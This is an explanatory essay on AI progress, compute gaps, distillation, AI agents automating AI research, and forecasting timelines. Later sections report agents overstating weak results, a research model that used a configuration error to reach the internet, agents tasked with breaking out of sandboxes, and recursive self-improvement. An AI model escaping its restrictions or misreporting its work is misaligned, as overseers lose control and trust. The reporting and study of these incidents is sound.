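The developer term includes everything that makes a company's models score better than their training compute predicts, not only the clever, secret methods that the phrase "secret sauce" suggests. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and teacher models among the possible causes.

Nvidia's effect is the largest, at about 61x, and much of it may come from distillation. The study's example of efficiency compares the smallest models that reached 15% on the test. Google's Flan-UL2 had used 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later used 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. But Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP matches the retraining alone, on about 94 billion tokens. Training the original on about 8 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Google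 used for Flan-UL2. The small model still takes less compute to run, but the comparison doesn't show that Nvidia could reach that score from scratch with a fiftieth of the training compute.

Microsoft similarly trained its small Phi models on a lot of text written by larger models. Both companies' large developer effects are therefore weak evidence of which group could build the best model with a given amount of compute.

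Developers can also prepare a model for the kind of question on the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread between individual models rose from 41x to 186x, and shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Doing so may have produced real mathematical skill, high scores on one kind of problem, or both.

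### Living with a tenfold compute gap

If compute matters most at the frontier, the groups with less of it should stay behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho doubts that better methods can fully make up for a gap that large.

Having less compute gives poorer groups a reason to invent methods that save it, as DeepSeek did with multi-head latent attention and GRPO. They may also take more risks, since their training runs are many times smaller than a richer company's and a failed one costs less. But Ho thinks the richer companies probably innovate faster overall, because they can test more ideas and benefit more from techniques whose gain grows with compute. Distillation probably makes up for only part of the difference.

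A short calculation shows how a tenfold gap in compute can go with a lag of only a few months. Suppose that the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and everyone's techniques improve threefold, so that effective compute grows by a factor G of 12 a year. A follower with R times less effective compute than the leader has what the leader had L years ago, where

G^L = R, or L = ln R / ln G.

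With R = 10, the lag is about 11 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, R falls to 3.3 and the lag to just under six months. This is close to the measured lags, although the inputs are rough and the calculation assumes that techniques spread immediately.

Under the formula, followers can also keep a steady lag as long as the ratio of compute stays the same. Ho suspects this has happened so far. If the ratio tripled, from 10 to 30, the lag in this example would rise from about six months to 11. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow for two or three years, because of American companies' new data centres and restrictions on selling chips to China. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between the countries may already be widening.

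Compute doesn't determine every ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored slightly higher on the index than Grok 4, which xAI had trained half a year earlier with perhaps 80 times as much compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came about eight months after GPT-5 and scored within a point of it, with roughly a seventh of the compute. But Kimi K2.5 overtook xAI partly because xAI had used its chips inefficiently, and the more efficient of the large American companies stayed ahead.

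### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these lags are gaps between release dates, and companies may hold a model back for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If the leader waits six months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of nine. The error equals the difference between the two delays, so it is zero if both wait equally long.

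Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the open-weight lag is probably too short, because leading closed companies sometimes withhold their best systems for safety or commercial reasons. Some models are also available to too few people to be compared properly. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not offer to the general public, had made one of the largest jumps in cybersecurity AISI had seen. Epoch AI's data from about June list an early version of that model without an ECI score, so it couldn't appear among the 17 leaders even if it was the strongest model at the time.

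The regression has the same weakness. A company may use its most efficient recipe in a model that it never releases, and the developer term then misses it. Followers have unreleased models too, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the net error is.

### Could one project outrun the rest?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project might get far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky expected that an AI system would at some point become much more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours.

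His main reason, given in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, was that an AI that improves its own design also becomes better at designing. He thought this feedback would either die out quickly or run away, and that a steady pace would require an unlikely balance. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on whether each round of fission causes slightly more or slightly fewer fissions than the last. A quantity that multiplies by 1.01 every round grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds, while one that multiplies by 0.99 nearly vanishes. Two projects could thus be almost equal shortly before one of them took off. *Hard Takeoff* added that a single insight or a sudden supply of hardware could cause a jump. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, he also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, so the leader's gains would mostly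 stay with the leader.

Hanson thought that AI would progress like most of the economy, through many modest improvements by many people. In *Shared AI Wins*, he argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, because projects that can use other people's parts beat those that make everything themselves. He also expected a capable AI to need a vast store of knowledge, more than any small team could collect alone. *I Heart CYC* praised a project that had spent more than two decades entering common-sense facts by hand. Hanson also pointed to the Industrial Revolution, which gave Britain a lead, but other countries copied its methods, traded with it, and never fell hopelessly behind.

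The distance between groups up to 2026 looks more like what Hanson described. The lead changed hands repeatedly, and followers stayed within about a year of the leader. DeepSeek took most of the techniques in its V3 model from elsewhere. Distillation also counts against Yudkowsky's doubt about exchanging knowledge. It works between models with different designs because they all read and write ordinary text.

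Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on how AI works. General learning methods extracted the models' knowledge from text. Hand-entered facts contributed very little, and nobody assembled today's models from compatible parts made by specialists. One change of design, the Transformer, accounts for much of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023. Hanson was right that the models would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but the companies got it by downloading what millions of people had already written.

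Compute does not fully fit either account. Frontier AI has depended on chips and data centres that take years to build, so it is hard for a small project with a brilliant idea to overtake everyone else overnight. But only a few companies can afford them, so far fewer groups could lead than in the economy Hanson described. A company that gained a large enough advantage in chips could slowly pull ahead without runaway feedback.

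Most of this evidence also comes from years in which people did nearly all the research, so it hardly tests Yudkowsky's feedback loop. A steady lag in months could become a much larger difference in capability if progress sped up. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag equals about 5 points, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If the leader advanced ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 47 points, or more than nine doublings. To keep the gap at 5 points, followers would have to cut their lag to 12 days, which they couldn't do if a new training run still took, say, three months.

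## AI agents as contributors

The feedback loop Yudkowsky described requires AI systems that do AI research, and by 2026 several groups were using agents for part of that work. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit code, run experiments and read the results. It can work for hours or days with little human help.

### How an agent runs experiments

A typical agent starts with a working training script, a score to improve and a budget. It changes the script, trains a model and compares the score with the best so far. It keeps the change if the score has improved and undoes it if not, then tries another. Agents on long projects also write notes to a file, because a model can take in only so much text at once and would otherwise lose track of what it had tried.

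An agent may test hundreds of changes, so it keeps some that seem to help only by chance. When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on the NanoGPT speedrun, both seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their programs.

### Agents on the speedrun

In 2025 agents had trouble even repeating improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by Zhao, Magka and colleagues, has 19 tasks in which an agent receives the code of one speedrun record and has to reproduce the next. Some versions add a hint, such as pseudocode or a paper-style description. Leading reasoning models struggled even with detailed hints.

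By April 2026 the contest's official list credited four records to agents, each with a human co-contributor. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. Two of the agents made calculations run faster on the chips, for example by improving how a program reads memory. Another, called Station, adjusted the learning rate and trained on shorter sequences at first. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR notes that a random sample of recent human records would have looked much the same. Nobody disclosed how much computing power the agents used, how often they had failed or how closely people had directed them.

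In a July test by METR, AI agents started from record 78, a training run of about 85.6 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. After METR rechecked the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, gains the size of one or two typical human records. METR estimates that human progress costs $2,500 for each 1%, so $10,000 would have bought about 4% from people.

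METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. METR put the horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, compared with about $250,000 of human labour on the whole speedrun. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human progress. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizons fall to $120 and $160, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks better software could reduce this.

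The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The changes the maintainer would have rejected included stopping training as soon as the loss touched the target. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found, but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing the same few settings.

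These results were already somewhat dated when they appeared. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Recursive's automated system had also made the record program about 2.8% faster in June.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on another track of the contest. On this track, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. For two weeks the company ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The two agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 time. Claude Code finished with a record of 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

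| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, before the agents exchanged notes | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps |
| First, after the exchange | not given | 3,205 steps |
| Second, with earlier results available to both | 3,040 steps | 3,037 steps |
| Third, also with earlier results | 2,930 steps | 2,950 steps |

Both agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods but relied on other people's ideas. In a separate session, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude Code's record uses Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human entrant had published. The agent found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and it then looked at the latest public entries. People intervened about 100 times in total, mostly to check progress.

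The agents also sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have discarded methods that work. This is roughly the reverse of the tuning mistake that Wen and colleagues found in papers on new optimizers. The agents rarely tried removing components. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code do so, removing harmful components saved about 20 steps, a third of its final margin over the human record.

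### Research questions without a score

The speedrun suits agents because every idea quickly gets a score. In much other research, people must first decide what evidence would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. For each question, Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

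One agent-written paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions close to the human authors' own. But they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the experiments, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 budget spent, although the agents could see how much remained and their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

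Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

Acceptance through blind review is also rather weak evidence that an agent can reliably do good research. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

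### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up research inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most for Anthropic's results. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

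Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5. These percentages are shares of work, so they don't mean that Claude made a quarter of the discoveries. If agents take over the easy quarter of the tasks and the hard tasks delay the rest, research may speed up very little.

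Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. No outside group seems to have checked the 26% figure, though Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

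METR has examined a related question, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. It reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In November it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR's review is better evidence than a company's rating of itself, but Anthropic redacted a good deal of the report, so other researchers can't fully check it.

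### When acceleration would sustain itself

A twofold speed-up may depend on how much computing a company gives its agents. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers, chips and other outside inputs.

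In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which does more research and so improves the algorithms further. But under the Jones law, each further improvement may also take more effort. The feedback wins if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research (λ/β in the Jones law), e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of ECI points gained per unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so e must exceed 1/6.5. Each added ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%.

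If algorithms become 1% more efficient, the next model gains about 0.065 ECI points. With r equal to 1, research effort has to rise by 1% to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If each ECI point adds 15% to research effort, a gain of 0.065 points supplies almost exactly that 1%. Growth speeds up if each point adds more than that and slows down if it adds less.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain in a model's score actually speeds up work by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview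 rather than Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because other estimates of algorithmic progress imply different values of r. An r of about 2.1 lowers the threshold to around 7%, which even the 9% average would exceed, while an r of about 0.4 raises it to around 40%. The calculation is therefore weak evidence either way, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to be rising.

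Even an acceleration that meets the condition could soon end. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and agents can improve only one, cutting its cost to zero makes training only twice as efficient. Further progress then depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Agents may also find techniques that help mainly in very large models, in which case progress would still require buying the chips for those models.

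### Many agents, fewer independent groups

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, more than the number of human researchers in most fields. But copies of one model have learned from the same data in the same way, so they may try many of the same things instead of searching independently.

METR compares research to picking apples to explain why a company can't double its gain by running a good agent twice. An agent can reach only some of the fruit. Suppose that a model can find 30 of 100 useful techniques, and that each copy has a 10% chance of finding each of the 30. One copy finds three on average, ten copies together find about 20, and a hundred find practically all 30. More copies then add nothing, and only a person or a different model can find the other 70. When a better model arrives, all its copies can suddenly reach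 more techniques, so agents' discoveries may come in bursts.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with equal numbers of human papers in the same research areas, scoring how much the ideas in each group differ from one another. The AI ideas averaged 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, which makes the AI ideas 7.5% less varied. Ideas from different models scored 0.570 when compared with each other, so using several models seems to close about a third of the gap. Nobody knows how many discoveries a difference of this size would prevent.

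Switching to another developer's model may not add much variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that models from various providers converge on similar solutions, mostly digital ones, though its tasks were general brainstorming, not AI research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a thousand AI-generated ideas could each look new beside the published literature and still follow only a handful of templates. Detecting this requires comparing the ideas with one another. The survey also cites a study in which ideas that had seemed highly novel did poorly once researchers carried them out.

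Agents may still add variety by differing from people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds that AI-generated proposals match human papers on the problem and the motivation many times more often than on the approach or the research plan. The agents used familiar methods on familiar tasks but paired them differently than people did. This would help if some of the unusual pairings worked, but comparing proposals with published papers can't show whether they do. Evidence about whole projects is also limited. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether agents become more alike when they carry out entire studies, and its subtitle describes the agents it examined as "methodologically diverse".

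In Prime Intellect's sessions, the two agents finished 196 steps apart before they exchanged notes, and they used largely different combinations of methods. Once both could see the earlier results, they finished within 3 steps of each other in the next session and within 20 in the last, with several of the same components. Sharing helped the weaker agent catch up, but it also made their programs more similar. Human research groups could face the same trade-off if most rely on the same two or three models for ideas.

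### Whether the results leave the company

Agents could help groups share what they learn. Prime Intellect published the logs of about 10,000 runs along with the agents' notes, so anyone can look up which changes failed. Human entrants rarely record their failures in such detail. Inside a company, thousands of agents can read a finding as soon as one of them writes it down.

The companies with the most agents have good reasons to keep such records private. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had withheld details of what was driving its speed-up, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might help others go faster. Rivals then have to use their own compute to repeat experiments that Anthropic's agents have already run.

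Other groups can pay to use many of the same models, so the ability to do this kind of research may spread even when the results don't. But they may have to use weaker agents, because the leading companies keep some of their best models for internal use. Employees who change jobs can still take findings with them, though they may remember fewer details after supervising thousands of automated experiments than after running a few dozen by hand.

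## What this implies for forecasting dates

Many forecasts still start by extending a past trend, even though AI agents may already have sped up research at a few companies. These forecasts are most reliable when the trend averages many separate advances, because averaging makes large deviations from it less likely.

### Why a total is steadier than its parts

Suppose that groups make n independent gains in a year, measured in doublings, with an average size m and a standard deviation s. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the year's total varies, relative to its size, by

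(√n × s) / (n × m) = (s/m) / √n.

METR counted 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun. If a year's progress consists of 77 gains, and s equals m, the total varies by 1/√77, or about 11%, while any single gain varies by 100%. A forecaster who knew the average rate would typically misjudge the arrival of a year's worth of progress by about six weeks. For four years' worth, the typical error would be about twelve weeks, so the error grows more slowly than the length of the forecast.

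A few large gains weaken this effect. In the speedrun, five steps supplied almost half of the doublings. If each gain's uncertainty equals its size, the total varies by at least 22%, about what 21 equal gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two techniques supplied 88% of the gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, and the same calculation for that period gives about 75%.

Shared causes matter more in long forecasts. A chip shortage, for example, might lower every group's gains by 20%. If the typical shared disturbance is that large, combining it with the 11% independent variation makes a year's total vary by √(11² + 20²), or about 23%. Over four years, the independent part shrinks to 6%, but the shared part stays at 20% if its cause lasts throughout, and the typical error in the forecast date is then about ten months.

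A lasting change in the growth of training compute makes forecasts even less accurate, because it shifts the average rate of progress and the errors keep growing in the same direction.

In Epoch AI's scores, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 12 times between OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by 0.3 to 6.0 points each time. The overall line is smooth partly because the index averages over benchmarks, so forecasts for a single skill are riskier. For example, nobody could have predicted from the index how much scores would jump on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

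### The faster rise after April 2024

The ECI has also changed pace once, which makes it a useful test of extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. When the data were resampled, two lines did better than one in 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the penalty for extra parameters.

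A forecaster in April 2024 could have extended the old rate of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.3 and predicted a score of 150 at the end of 2026. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, almost 17 months earlier. Chance variation in many small gains is a poor explanation for such a large error. If the yearly rate normally varied by 11%, an 85% rise in that rate would be almost eight standard deviations.

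Epoch AI's main explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, along with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

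On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so we can't tell from this test whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

WeirdML gave no sign of acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a real change. The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Forecasters shouldn't assume that work without automatic checks, such as management, sped up as much.

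The timing fits the explanation imperfectly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just outside its 90% interval. Some of this gap may come from the method, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, and a sudden jump in September could therefore have made the estimated bend earlier. More of it may come from the data. Epoch AI's table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.3 points and dates it to May 2024, but its later table gives the May version 127.2 and a September version 132.7. If the 132.3 belongs to the September version, it is dated four months too early, which would also make the estimated bend earlier.

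If the explanation is right, the techniques behind reasoning models changed the pace of the whole field. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's, so their gains had a shared cause and rose together. Counting research groups in early 2024 would not have helped a forecaster predict this.

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours". A common target for forecasts is a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

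log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4.

Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time gives the forecast wait. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend line starts.

| Doubling time | Period of the trend | Wait | Date, counting from mid-March 2026 | Date if the true starting value was 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 300 days | January 2027 | October 2026 |
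| 131 days | since 2023 | about 440 days | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 196 days | since 2019 | about 660 days | January 2028 | June 2027 |

The starting value is a lower bound because METR had too few long tasks. If a model solves most of the longest ones, its fitted curve crosses 50% at some length beyond them. A true value of 32 hours would shorten the forecast by one doubling time. On the fastest trend, a model would then have passed 167 hours in October, before METR published its longer tasks in November.

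The choice of trend changes the date by a year, far more than the starting value does. Recent results favour the fast trend. Epoch AI's table of METR's older measurements gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Reaching at least 16 hours about 13 months later required at least 4.1 doublings, averaging no more than about 94 days each. On the 196-day trend, the horizon would have been about 3.6 hours by then. But this comparison relies on one unusually strong model, and a period of faster growth can end abruptly.

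The ECI supports the middle row. Epoch AI's rough conversion equates 5 points with one doubling of the horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon doubles about every 130 days. Since the conversion comes partly from the same models, this is more a consistency check than separate evidence.

These dates apply to METR's kind of software task, at a 50% success rate. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, a month-long horizon would come 16 to 19 months later for computer use than for software tasks, if both skills improve equally fast. The dates in every row of the table are also calculated as if all doublings were equally hard, but Fithian found that some are much harder than others.

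A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, although the six included the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### The first group and the open-weight models

These dates are all for the first group to reach the level. That group is likely to get there sooner than any company named in advance, for the same reason that the first of ten searchers finds a technique before a typical one does. The leader can also differ from field to field. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that in September OpenAI's model led the overall ECI with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

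A government that wants to know when anyone could download and modify a model with a month-long horizon needs to add the average open-weight lag of four months, which moves January 2027 to May 2027 and January 2028 to May 2028. On the fastest trend, this lag means the leading model's horizon is about 2.6 times as long as the best open-weight model's at any given time.

Four months may be too short for this purpose. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model capability so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also replaced several benchmarks, so the two gaps are not on quite the same scale, but open-weight models tend to do worse on other private tests too. Even the 12-point figure understated the gap, because Moonshot had not yet released the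 weights of the model counted as the best open one.

Fogelson and colleagues count the time horizon as one of the measures on which a developer with a small fixed budget never catches up with the leaders. Open-weight models can still reach a time horizon of 167 hours, but the leaders will have passed it by then. Forecasters who care about a fixed danger, such as help with a particular kind of cyberattack, should therefore predict when open-weight models will become capable enough to pose it. The size of the gap between these models and the leaders matters more for questions about competition.

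If the leaders slow down, the followers' date also moves later, because they have fewer outputs to distil and fewer proven methods to copy. A reasonable first guess for the followers' date is the delayed frontier date plus a fixed lag, but the lag could shorten if the followers keep working while the leaders wait.

### The training pauses of 2026

If many groups contribute, a stop at one of them should barely slow the field. A pause at OpenAI came close to testing this in 2026. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had agents try to break out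 of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

There had been other interruptions that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

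Progress at the frontier did not visibly slow afterwards. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Both models dated from September. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

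The ECI record rose from 169 to 174 between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart and colleagues' November figures. That is 5 points in 67 days, while the trend of 14 points a year predicts 2.6. Both scores come from the same edition of the index, so the change of fitting method that Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* did not cause the rise. But a single release can easily score above the trend, so this is not evidence that the pauses sped up progress.

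Release dates weaken the test because developers start work on a model long before releasing it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so Anthropic had probably gathered most of its pretraining text before any of these pauses. A company can also release a finished model sooner to make up for a delay elsewhere, or hold it back for more safety tests. Any effect of the September pause may appear only in models released in 2027.

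Even with perfect dates, 11 days is too short a period to detect a slowdown in the field's progress. If OpenAI supplied half of that progress and all of its research stopped, the field would lose five and a half days of progress, or 0.2 ECI points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score alone is more than 6 points wide. OpenAI's research also didn't stop completely, since its staff could still analyse earlier results and plan experiments.

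OpenAI paused some training because its agents had become good enough to get around its controls, which is most likely to happen just after a large advance. Strong new models might therefore follow a pause even if the pause slowed research. Both companies paused some training in August for similar reasons, so a serious incident could stop several leading groups at once. In that case, having many groups would protect against delay much less than it seems to.

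A more convincing test would need a pause of many months and the dates when each company's unreleased models reached each level. Evaluators with access to internal scores, as METR had at Anthropic, could collect those dates.

### Extrapolations, models of one company and expert panels

Forecasters who extend a trend don't have to predict which group will make which discovery. METR extends the trend in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extended a doubling time of about seven months and projected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from METR's March 2026 result, even the slowest trend now reaches one month in January 2028. Horizons have kept growing exponentially, as the paper projected, but so far much faster than it projected.

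Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation of capability scores a naive forecast. In their data, the frontier score rises each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ECI record was 174 in November 2026, so the trend of 14 points a year would put it at about 188 in November 2027. That will be easy to check, but nobody knows which jobs a model with 188 points could do.

In her 2020 bio-anchors model, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI system might need, then estimated when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI recounts that her median was originally around 2050, and that the writer Scott Alexander has argued this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in algorithms and data. Her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

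Forecast dates depend heavily on how fast techniques improve. Suppose a goal needs a million times more effective compute than today's models have, and training compute doubles every year. The goal is about 14 years away if techniques become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but less than eight years away if they become three times as efficient each year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, models a single leading company in detail. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the company largely automates coding in early 2027, and its own AI systems then speed up its research. Collective progress matters less here because the outcome depends on whether the leader's acceleration sustains itself. When the group graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. In late 2025, the group's revised model predicted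 full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected partial automation to speed up research less. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons, close to the middle row of the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition is demanding, since a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

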